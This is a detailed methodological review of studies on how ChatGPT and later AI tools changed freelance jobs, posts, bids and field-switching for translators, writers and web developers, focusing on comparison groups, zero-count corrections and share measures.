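|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins or leaves | 40 → 30 | −25% |
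| Newcomers take 6 of the 30 jobs | 40 → 24 | −40% |
| 20 translators who had 4 of the 40 jobs close their accounts | 36 → 30 | −17% |
| 20 translators who had 12 of the 40 jobs close their accounts | 28 → 30 | +7% |

In the last two rows, researchers collected the profiles after some people had left, so the study misses those people. If busy translators leave, those who remain pick up some of their work, and the study finds a gain even though the market is shrinking. People who stop working but keep their profiles don't cause this problem, because the study records zero jobs for them.

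Besides newcomers, Qiao and colleagues probably miss anyone who had already closed an account, because they found freelancers through the platform's search. If the market totals come from the same profiles, they also leave out jobs done by people who later left, mostly in the earlier months. The market would then seem to have grown more or shrunk less than it did. Comparing it with construction design removes this bias only if construction designers left at the same rate.

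### Posts, bids and completed jobs

Liu and colleagues have the platform's complete records, so they avoid the problem of missing accounts. They sorted 1.6 million jobs into 1,082 submarkets using the skill tags that clients attach to posts. They classed 917 submarkets as exposed, because the skills resembled those of occupations with high AI exposure scores, and compared them with the remaining 165. The last column of the table includes the correction for adding 1, which uses the averages in the second column.

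| | Monthly average per exposed submarket before ChatGPT | Coefficient | Rough change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 47 | −0.221 | −20% |
| Clients who posted | 41 | −0.199 | −18% |
| Bids | 774 | −0.168 | −15% |
| Freelancers who bid | 443 | −0.141 | −13% |
| Completed jobs | 6 | −0.102 | −11% |

Fewer than one post in seven led to a completed job, and posts fell by nearly twice as much as completed jobs. A study of posts alone would have overstated how much work freelancers lost on this platform. The clients who stopped posting may have been the least likely to hire anyone. Posts did fall more in submarkets with low budgets (−0.295) than in those with high budgets (−0.185). Alternatively, clients may have found someone suitable more often because each post attracted more bids.

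Bids per post rose mainly in programming, where the coefficients were about −0.20 for posts and −0.09 for bids. In other exposed submarkets, posts and bids fell by almost the same amount (−0.235 and −0.239). Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller fall in programming bids to existing freelancers who moved into programming with ChatGPT's help, since the number of newcomers did not differ between programming and other exposed work. A programmer on this platform could therefore bid as often as before and still win less work. Completed jobs fell about as much in programming as elsewhere, which conflicts with the gain that Qiao and colleagues found for web developers.

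Newcomers probably don't explain existing freelancers' losses either. The number of newly registered freelancers who bid in an exposed submarket fell by about 14 percent relative to the comparison group, close to the 13 percent fall for all freelancers who bid, so bidding declined among both new and existing freelancers. In an analysis that extends the trend from before ChatGPT, posts dropped immediately, while bids showed no clear initial drop but declined over the following months.

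Two other studies measure only posts. Demirci and colleagues estimate that posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. This is close to the 20 percent for posts in the table, although they sorted jobs differently. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) divides posts into 116 clusters of similar skills and estimates falls of 20 to 50 percent in clusters where AI could replace the freelancer, such as writing and translation. Finer categories probably explain part of the wider range, because a broad category like "writing and coding" averages over jobs that AI does well and jobs it does badly.

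The evidence on images is less consistent. Demirci and colleagues find that job posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators came out. Liu and colleagues find almost no change in image-related posts between July and November 2022, and their margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 8 percent. When they include the months after ChatGPT's release, they can still rule out a fall of more than about 11 percent. The studies may differ enough in their platforms, comparison groups and definitions of image work to explain the conflicting results.

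### Writers on Upwork

Hui and colleagues (*Organization Science*, November 2024) counted accepted jobs per freelancer for 79,322 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared an affected group of writers, proofreaders and copyeditors with freelancers in less affected occupations, excluding those who work with images. They included only the roughly 85 percent of freelancers who offered services in a single occupation, so nobody belongs to both groups.

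After ChatGPT's release, Hui and colleagues find three changes for writers relative to the comparison group:

- Jobs a month fell by 2.0 percent.
- The chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points.
- In months when they did get work, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 percent.

These figures cannot all be ordinary percentages. If fewer writers found work, and those who did had 4.7 percent fewer jobs, total jobs should have fallen by more than 4.7 percent. The likely explanation is again the treatment of zeros. Hui and colleagues use the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. When the average is only 0.35 jobs a month, this function shrinks percentage changes much as adding 1 before taking the logarithm does.

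The second and third figures give a better idea of how far the number of jobs fell. Hui and colleagues describe the 1.2 points as a drop of about 10 percent from the baseline. Combined with the 4.7 percent drop in the third figure, that means total jobs fell by roughly 14 percent (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). If the baseline is instead the sample-wide average, where freelancers started a job in 18 percent of months, the fall is about 11 percent. Both results are far above the 2 percent that the study's introduction and conclusion report. The first version, from August 2023, has the same discrepancy. It used logarithms and a larger sample of 92,547 freelancers, but its three estimates were the same.

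Hui and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because ChatGPT also affected the comparison group to some extent. They are right if ChatGPT reduced that group's work too. But if some of those freelancers gained, as web developers did according to Qiao and colleagues, the comparison would overstate the writers' losses. Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so their data also omit writers who had closed their accounts in the first five months after ChatGPT's release.

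They find similar effects for freelancers who work with images. After the first of the new image generators appeared in April 2022, these freelancers' chance of starting a job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points. The sample-wide average was 24 percent. This supports Demirci and colleagues' finding that image generators reduced demand, though the fall looks smaller in accepted jobs than in job posts.

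Hui and colleagues also report larger losses for writers with higher past earnings or a "Top Rated" badge. As in the earlier example of experienced translators, these writers probably had more jobs a month, so the same percentage loss would produce a larger coefficient. Comparing the groups' job counts before and after would help to settle whether these writers lost a greater share of their jobs.

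### Three years later

Most of these estimates cover less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Siddiq and Zhang follow 49,610 Upwork freelancers from the start of 2021 to March 2026. They fit a straight line between AI exposure and the change in contracts per quarter, instead of dividing occupations into two groups. They estimate that contracts fell by 7.0 percent in the most exposed category relative to a category with no exposure. From April 2025 to March 2026, the estimated fall was 9.6 percent.

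They too add 1 before taking logarithms, and 52 percent of the quarterly counts are zero. At the average of 2.17 contracts a quarter, the correction gives falls of about 10 percent overall and 14 percent in the last year. These figures are for translation, which has the highest exposure on the scale. The straight line implies an overall fall of only about 3 percent at the sample's average exposure, which is a bit under a third of the maximum.

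This is much less than the rough 30 percent for translators in Qiao and colleagues' data, even though Siddiq and Zhang study a period with far better models. Part of the gap may arise because the straight line has to fit 102 job categories at once. If translators lost much more than other exposed freelancers, the line would understate their losses. The comparison groups also differ. If construction designers had an unusually good 2023, comparing against them would exaggerate translators' losses and understate web developers' gains.

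Which freelancers a study includes matters more over a period this long. Siddiq and Zhang include only people who had at least one contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. Of the 201,857 profiles they found, 151,259 had no contract in 2022, and an unknown number of those belong to people who started later. By 2026, these newcomers may have been doing a substantial part of the work in exposed fields. The 9.6 percent therefore measures the change for established freelancers who kept their accounts, and the total number of contracts in those fields could have fallen by more or less than that.

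## The comparison group and the disputed case of web developers

Suppose 100 web developers accept 40 jobs a month both before and after ChatGPT's release. If 100 construction designers go from 40 jobs a month to 36, difference-in-differences estimates a gain of four jobs a month for the developers, which looks like complementarity. Compared with photographers who go from 40 jobs to 44, the developers' same record produces an estimated loss of four, which looks like substitution.

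AI must not affect a good comparison group, but the season, the economy and changes to the platform must affect it about as much as they affect the field under study. Such a group is hard to find. App developers have similar clients to web developers but use the same AI tools, while fields that AI barely affects usually have different clients and busy seasons.

### The case for construction design

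Qiao and colleagues chose construction design as the comparison group mainly because they expected AI to have little effect on it. They cite exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues that place it among the fields ChatGPT affects least. They add that the building industry is slow to adopt digital tools because it is fragmented and relies on specialised skills. Attempts to build ChatGPT into design programs such as Revit were still at the concept stage.

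These reasons address only the first condition. For the second, the researchers ran three checks.

They first measured the gap between developers and designers in each month before the release, relative to October 2022. The developers' five coefficients for accepted jobs lie between −0.021 and +0.027, and none differs significantly from zero. But each has a margin of error of about ±0.04, so this check could miss a drift two-thirds as large as the estimated effect of +0.062.

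They then gave each field its own straight-line trend, which shrank both estimates by about a third. This removes steady drift but would not remove a sudden drop in construction design at the start of 2023. For translators, whose losses built up over the year, the trend may also remove part of AI's real effect.

The third check was the synthetic control, which reduced the original estimates by about 40 percent. The researchers also ran an equivalence test on the months before the release, and both fields passed. This test is harder to pass than an ordinary one because it requires evidence that the differences are small, whereas noisy data can pass an ordinary test by hiding real differences.

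The matching, trend and reweighting checks all still compare everyone with construction designers, so a bad 2023 in construction design would distort the results of all three. The standard errors would not reveal this problem. The developers' standard error of 0.011 reflects variation among 3,139 workers, but the comparison involves only two fields, and a shock to either one affects everybody in it.

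### The photography test

One way to look for such a shock is to apply the method to fields that AI should hardly affect. If construction design is a sound comparison group, the estimated effects in those fields should be close to zero.

Qiao and colleagues' additional fields include photography, project management and information security, which score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 on Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scale, also taken from Eloundou and colleagues. The scale has no category for construction design, the comparison group, but architecture scores 0.16 and 3D modelling 0.18. The three fields therefore seem less exposed than the comparison group, yet all three show gains against it. Photography's gain of +0.214 is the largest "productivity effect" in Qiao and colleagues' study.

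Subtracting one field's coefficient from the others approximates the results with that field as the comparison group. The last column includes the correction for adding 1 to job counts.

| Comparison field | AI exposure | Translators | Web developers | Rough change in developers' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction design | about 0.16 | −0.094 | +0.062 | +22% |
| Information security | 0.09 | −0.149 | +0.007 | +2% |
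| Project management | 0.05 | −0.194 | −0.038 | −13% |
| Photography | 0.02 | −0.308 | −0.152 | −49% |

The translators' result has the same sign in every row, and would with any field in the study as the comparison group, because translation has the lowest coefficient. Web developers could show a gain, a loss or no change, depending on the comparison group. The average coefficient of the other 13 fields, counting construction design as zero, is +0.065, so web development did about as well as the typical field on the platform.

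These calculations are rough because Qiao and colleagues matched each field to different construction designers. The subtraction is exact only if the designers matched to developers and those matched to photographers had the same change in jobs. Developers outperformed photographers only if their matched designers did better than the photographers' by more than 0.152, which is a large gap for two groups drawn from the same 5,418 people. Fields whose workers have more jobs a month also get larger coefficients for the same percentage change, which could inflate photography's coefficient.

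Photography's coefficient was already +0.139 in the first two months of 2023, more than twice web development's. A defender of the original result could reply that photographers gain from AI too, since they can use ChatGPT to write proposals and advertise, and other AI tools to edit pictures. The exposure score does not cover the editing tools because it concerns language models. Still, it seems unlikely that help with proposals and editing did more for photographers than help with code did for programmers.

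A better reply is that demand for photography rose for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the return of events after the pandemic. This would make photography a poor comparison group, as the implausible 49 percent loss for developers also suggests. But if ordinary changes in demand can produce a coefficient of +0.214 for photographers, they can easily produce one of +0.062 for web developers.

Construction design may also have been unusually weak. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and higher rates tend to reduce building. Qiao and colleagues do not examine whether this affected freelance designers. Matching web developers directly to workers in several low-exposure fields would show how much the result depends on any one field.

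### Using exposure scores instead of one comparison field

A continuous exposure design, like the straight line that Siddiq and Zhang fit, draws on more than one field, so a bad year in any one of them affects the estimate less.

A rough check is to fit a straight line to Qiao and colleagues' published coefficients for 13 fields, using Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scores. The line starts at about +0.17 for a field with no exposure and falls to about −0.07 for translation. For web development, which scores 0.31, it predicts +0.08, close to the actual +0.062. Developers therefore did about as well as their exposure would predict, and worse than the line predicts for an unexposed field. For a field as exposed as construction design, the line predicts about +0.12, but construction design's coefficient is zero by definition. That gap is about twice the typical field's distance from the line. This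 also suggests that construction design had a bad year, though a line fitted to only 13 points is weak evidence.

Siddiq and Zhang's own line is fitted to far more data. Before ChatGPT, the relationship between exposure and contracts was fairly stable, with a typical deviation of 0.018, about a quarter of the size of the estimated effect for the most exposed category (−0.073). At web development's exposure score, their line implies a coefficient of about −0.03. But the line is fitted to all kinds of work, so this figure is not an estimate of what happened to developers.

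The design has two weaknesses that matter for coding. One is the scores. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to match Upwork's categories to standard occupations, and similar kinds of programming ended up far apart:

| Upwork category | Matched occupation | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack, back-end and mobile development | Software developers | 0.05 |
| Web and front-end development | Web developers | 0.31 |
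| Scripts and utilities | Computer programmers | 0.43 |

Full-stack developers build whole websites, but the analysis treats them as almost unexposed to AI, so they help set the baseline for more exposed freelancers. Graphic designers score zero for exposure, although image generators can do some of their work. If AI reduced demand in these fields, the estimated losses in more exposed fields are too small.

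The other weakness of fitting a single line is that it would average opposite effects if AI replaced translators but helped equally exposed developers. A related problem is that nobody knows in advance what shape the relationship between exposure and jobs should have, so Liu and colleagues mainly compare two groups. They also tried a continuous score, three exposure groups, and a different set of scores, and posts fell in exposed submarkets each time. In the three-group version, the coefficient was −0.258 for the most exposed submarkets and −0.183 for the middle group, both relative to the least exposed.

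### When freelancers change fields

A field can also become a bad comparison group because people move in or out of it. If translators who lose work start taking construction design jobs, the designers already there get fewer jobs. This drop in the comparison group hides part of the translators' loss and makes web developers look more successful than they are.

Construction designers can also leave their field. Qiao and colleagues count only jobs in a worker's main field, so a designer who uses ChatGPT to take on coding work may appear to have fewer jobs. About a third of construction designers' jobs were already outside construction design, so many designers had other work to turn to. The average number of jobs per designer would not fall if others in the sample took the jobs they gave up, but it would if newcomers did.

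Liu and colleagues found that many freelancers changed the work they bid on. Among 132,260 people who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release, the share of programming in the jobs they bid on averaged about a third, and it rose by 5 percentage points after the release. It rose 2.3 points more for freelancers who had bid only on exposed work than for those who had bid only on less exposed work. This difference was 10.8 points among people who had earned money on the platform before and slightly negative among those who had not, so the freelancers moving into programming were mostly people who already had some success.

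Because programming is exposed to AI, these moves between fields mainly affect comparisons among exposed fields. Liu and colleagues say that they measure relative changes with the moves included and do not try to estimate what would have happened if no one had moved. They consider job posts more reliable than bids because clients mostly post when they need work done and do not move between fields as freelancers do.

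Freelancers switching fields probably doesn't explain construction design's weakness, because switching changes who does the jobs more than how many jobs there are. In Qiao and colleagues' market totals, construction design also declined relative to nine of the 11 additional fields. Clients must have hired for less construction design, more of the other work, or both.

### Separate estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

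The choice of comparison group also affects the evidence for an inflection point. That evidence holds only if no field goes from losses to gains as AI improves. The table gives some of Qiao and colleagues' estimates for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's original model, and for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023.

| Field | Effect of GPT-3.5 | Further effect of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.074 | −0.025 |
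| Business writing | −0.045 | −0.043 |
| Web development | +0.061 | +0.001 |
| Information security | +0.106 | −0.064 |
| Financial planning | +0.100 | −0.032 |
| Project management | +0.078 | +0.027 |
| Photography | +0.139 | +0.094 |

With project management as the comparison group, still no field goes from a loss to a gain. With photography, every field loses both times, so none has a honeymoon phase. With information security, eight of the 13 other fields lose first and then gain, including translation (−0.180, then +0.039) and web development (−0.045, then +0.065). Qiao and colleagues could argue that information security is a misleading comparison because GPT-4 harmed it, but their only evidence of that harm comes from comparing it with construction design.

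Seasonal differences could also explain these results. The two separate estimates match the monthly coefficients only if March counts as "after GPT-4", so the GPT-3.5 estimates must come from just January and February 2023. The data include no January or February from before ChatGPT, so if those months are always slower for construction design than for other fields, the difference will look like a gain from GPT-3.5. That apparent gain will then shrink in spring, which could look like a loss from GPT-4. All four fields that Qiao and colleagues classify as going from gains to losses fit this pattern, and relative to construction design, all four still had more work than before ChatGPT.

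The second estimate also includes everything else that changed after February, such as more clients learning to use the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 was at first available mainly to paying subscribers, so its effect may have taken longer to appear.

For web developers, the second coefficient is almost zero (+0.001), even though GPT-4 was better at coding than its predecessor. This could mean that AI was near the theory's inflection point for web development, where a small improvement makes little difference, or that few developers and clients had switched to GPT-4. Qiao and colleagues count web development among the fields that gained from both models, but this coefficient does not support that.

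### Why the studies disagree about coding

There were good reasons to expect web developers to gain. Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a simple web server 55.8 percent faster than those without it. They also argue that a website takes planning, design and debugging that ChatGPT could not do alone. But other researchers find that coding work fell. Demirci and colleagues' main estimate combines writing and coding, but Demirci told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that demand fell by about 30 percent for writing and 20 percent for software.

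| | Qiao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Web development | Submarkets where most skill tags involve programming | Software |
| What they count | Jobs accepted by existing freelancers | Posts and completed jobs in each submarket | Posts |
| Comparison group | Construction designers | 165 less exposed submarkets | Jobs that rely on manual skills |
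| Period after release | January to October 2023 | December 2022 to August 2023 | Eight months (main estimate) |
| Result for coding | Up 6% as published, about 22% after correction | Posts down about 19%, completed jobs about 11% | Posts down about 20% |

The two study periods overlap too much to explain the disagreement about web developers. The gain Qiao and colleagues found was already present in January 2023 and remained in August, when Liu and colleagues' data end.

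Qiao and colleagues count accepted jobs, while Demirci and colleagues count job posts, and this difference could reconcile their results. Clients might post fewer coding jobs but hire someone for more of them, so that posts fall while accepted jobs rise. That doesn't explain the results of Liu and colleagues, who find that completed programming jobs also fell.

The definition of the field does not seem to explain the disagreement either. "Programming" is broader than web development, but Liu and colleagues also estimate results by type of language. Scripting languages, such as JavaScript and PHP, are the closest match to web development. Posts fell by about 17 percent in submarkets that mainly use scripting languages and 21 percent in those that mainly use compiled ones, which are usually harder to learn. Bids fell significantly only for compiled languages, perhaps because ChatGPT makes scripting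 easier to take up. If so, existing web developers should have faced more competition for fewer jobs, which makes a gain in their accepted jobs harder to explain.

Job size may help explain why the results differ between the platforms. On Liu and colleagues' platform, the average programming job paid $345, and a client may be able to do a job that small with ChatGPT. Web development jobs in Qiao and colleagues' data averaged over $2,000, although the matched developers typically had smaller projects. Larger projects leave more for a human to do, so AI could have reduced work on one platform and increased it on the other. Freelancers' locations probably matter less. About 92 percent of the freelancers in Liu and colleagues' main group come from developing economies, and Qiao and colleagues find smaller gains for developers outside the United States, but their coefficient for that group is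 still positive, at +0.056.

The remaining explanation is the comparison group, which could account for the disagreement by itself. With project management instead of construction design as the comparison, the estimated drop in web developers' accepted jobs would be roughly 13 percent, close to the 11 percent that Liu and colleagues find for completed programming jobs. The match is partly luck, since both figures depend on rough corrections, but it shows that the two datasets need not conflict.

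Liu and colleagues' comparison group is also the stronger one, because a bad year in one field has little effect on an average across 165 submarkets. Their analysis that extends the earlier trend uses no comparison group, and in it posts fell by about 10 percent at once and then by roughly another 5 percent each month. A boom in the comparison group therefore can't explain the fall, but this estimate includes any general slowdown on the platform as well as the effect of AI. They also tested 30 November 2021 as a false release date for ChatGPT and found no significant effect, so the fall doesn't just happen every winter.

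The evidence suggests that freelance coding work fell during 2023, at least for small projects. In Qiao and colleagues' data, web developers did much better than translators, by about 0.16 on the study's scale, and this gap barely depends on the comparison group. But the data do not establish that AI gave developers more work than they would otherwise have had.

### After coding agents

The data behind these coding estimates end in 2023, when a programmer typically asked a chatbot for a piece of code and pasted it into a project. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with much less supervision, have since spread. They could affect developers differently than chatbots did, because a client with no programming skills can now get a working website from an agent, while a developer can take on much larger projects. Siddiq and Zhang have data from this period but do not report a separate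 result for coding. Their scores also measure what a language model can do by itself, which leaves out much of what an agent adds.

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) provides newer evidence from ordinary employment, using data on nearly all online job vacancies in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to those for senior developers. Mechanical engineering, the paper's comparison field, had no such fall, so a general drop in hiring of junior staff is unlikely to be the cause. But the estimate does not show whether software work grew or shrank overall, because junior vacancies would fall relative to senior ones if employers wanted fewer juniors or if AI made them want more seniors.

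Freelancer (2026), which runs a freelance platform, reports on its blog that US job postings for software developers rose by roughly 15 percent after February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code. Postings across the economy fell by about 7 percent over the same period. The company benefits from good news about freelance work, and comparing developer postings with all postings does not separate the effect of coding agents from that of a recovery in technology hiring. Even if AI did raise employers' demand for developers, freelancers might not benefit, because a company whose own developers work faster has less need for outside help.

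## The share of a worker's jobs in their main field

Translators who accept fewer translation jobs may have less work overall, or they may have replaced translation with editing, teaching or programming. A count of translation jobs doesn't distinguish between these cases. Qiao and colleagues therefore also measure the focal share, the proportion of a worker's accepted jobs that are in their main field. If translators are leaving translation, this share should fall even when they accept as many jobs overall as before.

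Many freelancers on the platform already had other work to turn to. Translation made up only 64.5 percent of the translators' jobs, and web development about 80 percent of the web developers' jobs.

### Down for translators, up for developers

After ChatGPT's release, translators' focal share, the share of their jobs in their main field, fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to construction designers, and web developers' rose by 6.4 points. The share is not logged, so these estimates avoid the problem of adding 1 to job counts before taking logs. Seasonality doesn't explain the changes either, since the monthly coefficients for only May to October of each year give a fall of about 6.4 points for translators and a rise of about 6.5 for developers.

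The translators' decline is less robust than the developers' gain. It shrinks to 3.8 points when each field has its own time trend and to 2.2 points with the synthetic control, while the developers' gain shrinks less, to 5.2 and 4.3 points. The doubts about construction design as a comparison group also apply here. Photographers' focal share rose by 12.6 points relative to construction designers, so comparing developers with photographers instead would turn the developers' gain into a loss of about 6 points.

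A fall of 5.7 points is about a third of the translators' average share over the whole period, which was only 0.169. The average is this low, even though these people did most of their work in translation, because of how the researchers treat months without work.

### Months with no work count as zero

If a worker accepts no jobs at all in a month, the focal share is zero divided by zero, which has no value. Qiao and colleagues record it as zero, the same value they give to a month in which a translator accepts only editing jobs. The average share therefore has two parts:

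average focal share = chance of an active month × average share within active months

Translators accepted at least one translation job in about 19 percent of months. In those months, translation made up about 89 percent of their jobs on average (0.169 / 0.19). The 19 percent counts only months with a recorded price, so the true percentage of months with translation work may be slightly higher. For web developers, the same division gives 108 percent, which is impossible, so some months with web work must lack a recorded price.

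Most monthly values of the focal share are exactly 0 or 1, so in practice it mainly shows whether someone had any work in their field that month. The translators' share averages 0.169, and a share with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.375, a limit it reaches only if every value is 0 or 1. Their standard deviation is 0.356. The web developers' is 0.406, against a limit of 0.415.

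This makes a fall in the share hard to interpret. Suppose Bruno, Clara and David each accept four translation jobs a month for ten months. Over the next ten months:

- Bruno accepts two translation jobs and two editing jobs every month.
- Clara accepts four translation jobs a month for five months and has no work in the other five.
- David accepts four translation jobs a month for five months and four editing jobs a month for the other five.

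| | All jobs | Translation jobs | Active months | Share within active months | Average focal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of them, before | 40 | 40 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bruno, after | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clara, after | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| David, after | 40 | 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Focal share falls by the same amount for all three, but only Clara has less work. Reporting the two parts separately would distinguish Bruno, who switched fields within each month, from Clara, who lost whole months of work. It would not distinguish Clara from David, because a month in which a translator only edits does not count as an active month. Telling them apart requires counting the months with any accepted job, which is ten for David and five for Clara.

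Qiao and colleagues don't report active months and the share within those months separately, but their averages narrow the possible explanations. If translators had as many active months as before, translation's share of their jobs in those months would have had to drop from about 89 percent to about 59 percent, a drastic change in under a year. Web developers who had web work in a month usually had nothing else, so their share in those months could hardly rise. Most of their 6.4-point gain must therefore come from having more months with web work, or from construction designers having fewer months with design work.

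The translators' result probably also comes mostly from fewer active months. If so, the focal share largely reflects the same decline as the job counts, and the two falls are similar in size, about a third in the share and roughly 30 percent in jobs. It is unknown whether the lost months were like Clara's or like David's. Months like David's seem to have been common, because translation made up 89 percent of the work within active months but only 64.5 percent of all the translators' jobs. Much of their other work probably came in months with no translation, although a few people with very many other jobs could produce the same gap. The researchers collected complete work histories, so they could estimate the effect on all accepted jobs, in any field, which would show whether translators found other work.

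The focal share is more informative when it moves differently from the job count. Language tutors and interpreters accepted fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release (−0.071), but their focal share did not change (−0.001). A tutor who goes from three teaching jobs a month to two, and takes no other jobs, has a share of 1 throughout. These freelancers may have had fewer jobs in the months they worked, but no more months without tutoring or interpreting.

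The share is also relevant to the suggestion that experienced translators anticipated trouble and left. Their focal share fell by 8.3 points, compared with 3.1 for less experienced translators. (The share and earnings columns in the published table appear to be swapped, and these are the figures that fit the main results.) As with the job counts, this gap could appear even if both groups' shares fell by the same proportion. Even a real difference would not show whether experienced translators moved to another field, left the platform or looked for translation work and failed to find it.

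### Evidence that freelancers change fields

AI could make it easier to take on unfamiliar work. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI report on work-related ChatGPT messages that involve the tasks of a particular occupation. In 43.5 percent of those messages, the occupation was not the user's own. This shows that people attempt work outside their occupation, but not whether they get paid for it.

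On freelance platforms, the evidence on switching comes mainly from bids. For each job a freelancer bids on, Liu and colleagues calculate the proportion of skill tags that involve programming, then average these proportions over the month. The measure has a value only in months when the freelancer bids, about 42 percent of all months. Unlike the focal share, it doesn't fall when someone stops working. But it leaves out freelancers who stop bidding, who may be the ones AI has hurt most.

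As the previous section described, this programming share rose by 5 points after ChatGPT's release, and it rose more among people who had bid on exposed work. That extra rise was 7.0 points for freelancers with a perfect average rating and 1.4 points for everyone else. Most of the second group had no ratings, because three-quarters of the freelancers had never received a review. The comparison is therefore mainly between people with and without a record on the platform, rather than between good and bad workers.

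The rise is consistent with writers and translators moving into programming. But exposed work includes programming, so some of the rise could come from people who already wrote code and began bidding on more of it. The stronger evidence for a move out of text work is that bids held up better in programming than in other exposed fields, even though posts fell about equally in both.

Liu and colleagues also examine whether switching protected earnings. Among exposed freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT, those who switched had no significant change in total earnings relative to less exposed freelancers (+0.070), while those who did not switch had a clear fall (−0.208). This is weak evidence that switching helped, because the researchers grouped people by what they did after the release, and those who switched may have been more capable or more determined anyway. They also count any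 increase in the programming share as a switch, however small. Freelancers who already bid only on programming jobs could not increase their share, so they count as not switching. When the analysis includes people with no earlier earnings, neither group shows a significant change.

*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2026) studies moves between any fields, not just into programming. It compares established freelancers whose work before ChatGPT was more exposed to AI with those whose work was less exposed. The more exposed freelancers shifted their bids away from their earlier fields and toward higher-value contracts.

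An earlier version of this research, *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), used Upwork data to measure directly whether freelancers switched fields. One measure is whether the field a freelancer bids in most often has changed from the previous three months. The other, cosine similarity, compares how a freelancer's bids are spread across fields with how they were spread before. It is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have no field in common. A translator whose bids go from 80 percent translation and 20 percent editing to the reverse would score about 0.47. By both measures, freelancers changed fields more after ChatGPT's release than in the same period a year earlier.

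The versions differ on the value of the jobs that freelancers bid for. In a May 2025 revision, Yiu and colleagues reported that where demand fell, freelancers changed fields or left the platform. Where more freelancers were competing, they mostly stayed in their field but bid on lower-value jobs. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives copywriting and translation as examples of falling demand, and software development and data analytics as examples of increased competition. The 2026 finding that freelancers moved toward higher-value contracts could be compatible with this if the shift comes mainly from people leaving fields like writing. The move between fields is the more secure result because it appears in every version.

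Yiu and colleagues also find that highly skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields, whereas Liu and colleagues find that successful freelancers moved into programming the most. The two studies define skill differently. Liu and colleagues use ratings and past earnings per bid, while the 2024 version of Yiu and colleagues' work uses the skill level clients asked for in the jobs a freelancer had completed. A data-entry worker with perfect reviews would count as highly skilled only under Liu and colleagues' definition, and would lose less specialised knowledge by switching fields than a patent translator would.

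Bids show which jobs freelancers are trying to get, and these can differ greatly from the jobs they do get. According to Knowledge at Wharton, established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids after ChatGPT's release, while total contracts and earnings on the platform stayed steady. Liu and colleagues' measure would count a translator who starts bidding on programming jobs as having changed fields, even if the translator never wins one and the record of accepted jobs shows no change. No study has yet tracked which jobs translators accepted in place of lost translation work.

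### A field's share of the whole platform

A field's share of a platform is its posts divided by all posts on the platform, whereas the focal share is a worker's jobs in their main field divided by all of that worker's jobs. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if clients post less web development and half the developers leave, web development's share of the platform may shrink while the remaining developers do only web development.

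Chin and colleagues compare each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in the second half of 2025 with its share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2023. They count a category as relatively more common on ChatGPT if its ChatGPT share is larger. Of the 63 categories, 43 were consistent with substitution and 20 were not. The table shows where the 20 exceptions fall.

| | Gained share on Upwork | Lost share on Upwork |
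|---|---|---|
| Relatively more common on ChatGPT | 6 categories | Fits substitution |
| Relatively more common on Upwork | Fits substitution | 14 categories |

Content writing clearly fits the pattern expected if generative AI replaces freelancers. It made up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations sampled between January 2025 and June 2026. Its share of Upwork posts fell by 0.57 percentage points in a year, to 1.3 percent in the first half of 2026.

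The method makes substitution harder to find because it uses the 2023 Upwork share as the baseline for both the comparison with ChatGPT and the later change in share. If a category happened to have unusually many posts in early 2023, it will look relatively uncommon on ChatGPT and will also tend to lose share afterwards. Some of the 14 categories in the bottom right of the table could be there for this reason.

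The ChatGPT sample is also a poor guide to how much AI does in some fields. It covers consumer accounts, including personal conversations, but not the coding agents that many people now use to build software. Web development accounts for only 0.46 percent of the conversations, so the method treats it as work that people still mostly hire others to do. If clients stopped hiring web developers because a coding agent could build their sites, the method would count the drop in web development's share as evidence against substitution.

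Web development's share of posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest loss of any category. Mobile development had the largest gain, rising 2.27 points to 7.8 percent of posts, so the two categories together gained 0.29 points. Coding agents can write mobile apps too, so AI's ability to write code cannot by itself explain both changes. Clients may be asking for apps instead of websites, or describing similar projects differently.

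Even a large change in share says nothing about whether a field has more or less work. Suppose web development starts with 150 of a platform's 1,000 posts and then loses two points of share:

| | All posts | Web development posts | Share | Change in web development posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | |
| Second year, if the platform grows | 2,000 | 260 | 13% | +73% |
| Second year, if the platform shrinks | 800 | 104 | 13% | −31% |

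Shares also add up to 100 percent, so a boom in one category lowers the shares of the others even if clients post just as many jobs in them. Chin and colleagues say their comparison doesn't measure marketplace growth or ChatGPT's effect on demand.

They do not publish the total number of posts, but they say that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between 2023 and 2025, so the total fell. A category could therefore gain share even as clients posted fewer jobs in it. Video and animation, for example, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. If total posts fell by a quarter over the same period, clients posted about as many video and animation jobs at the end as at the start.

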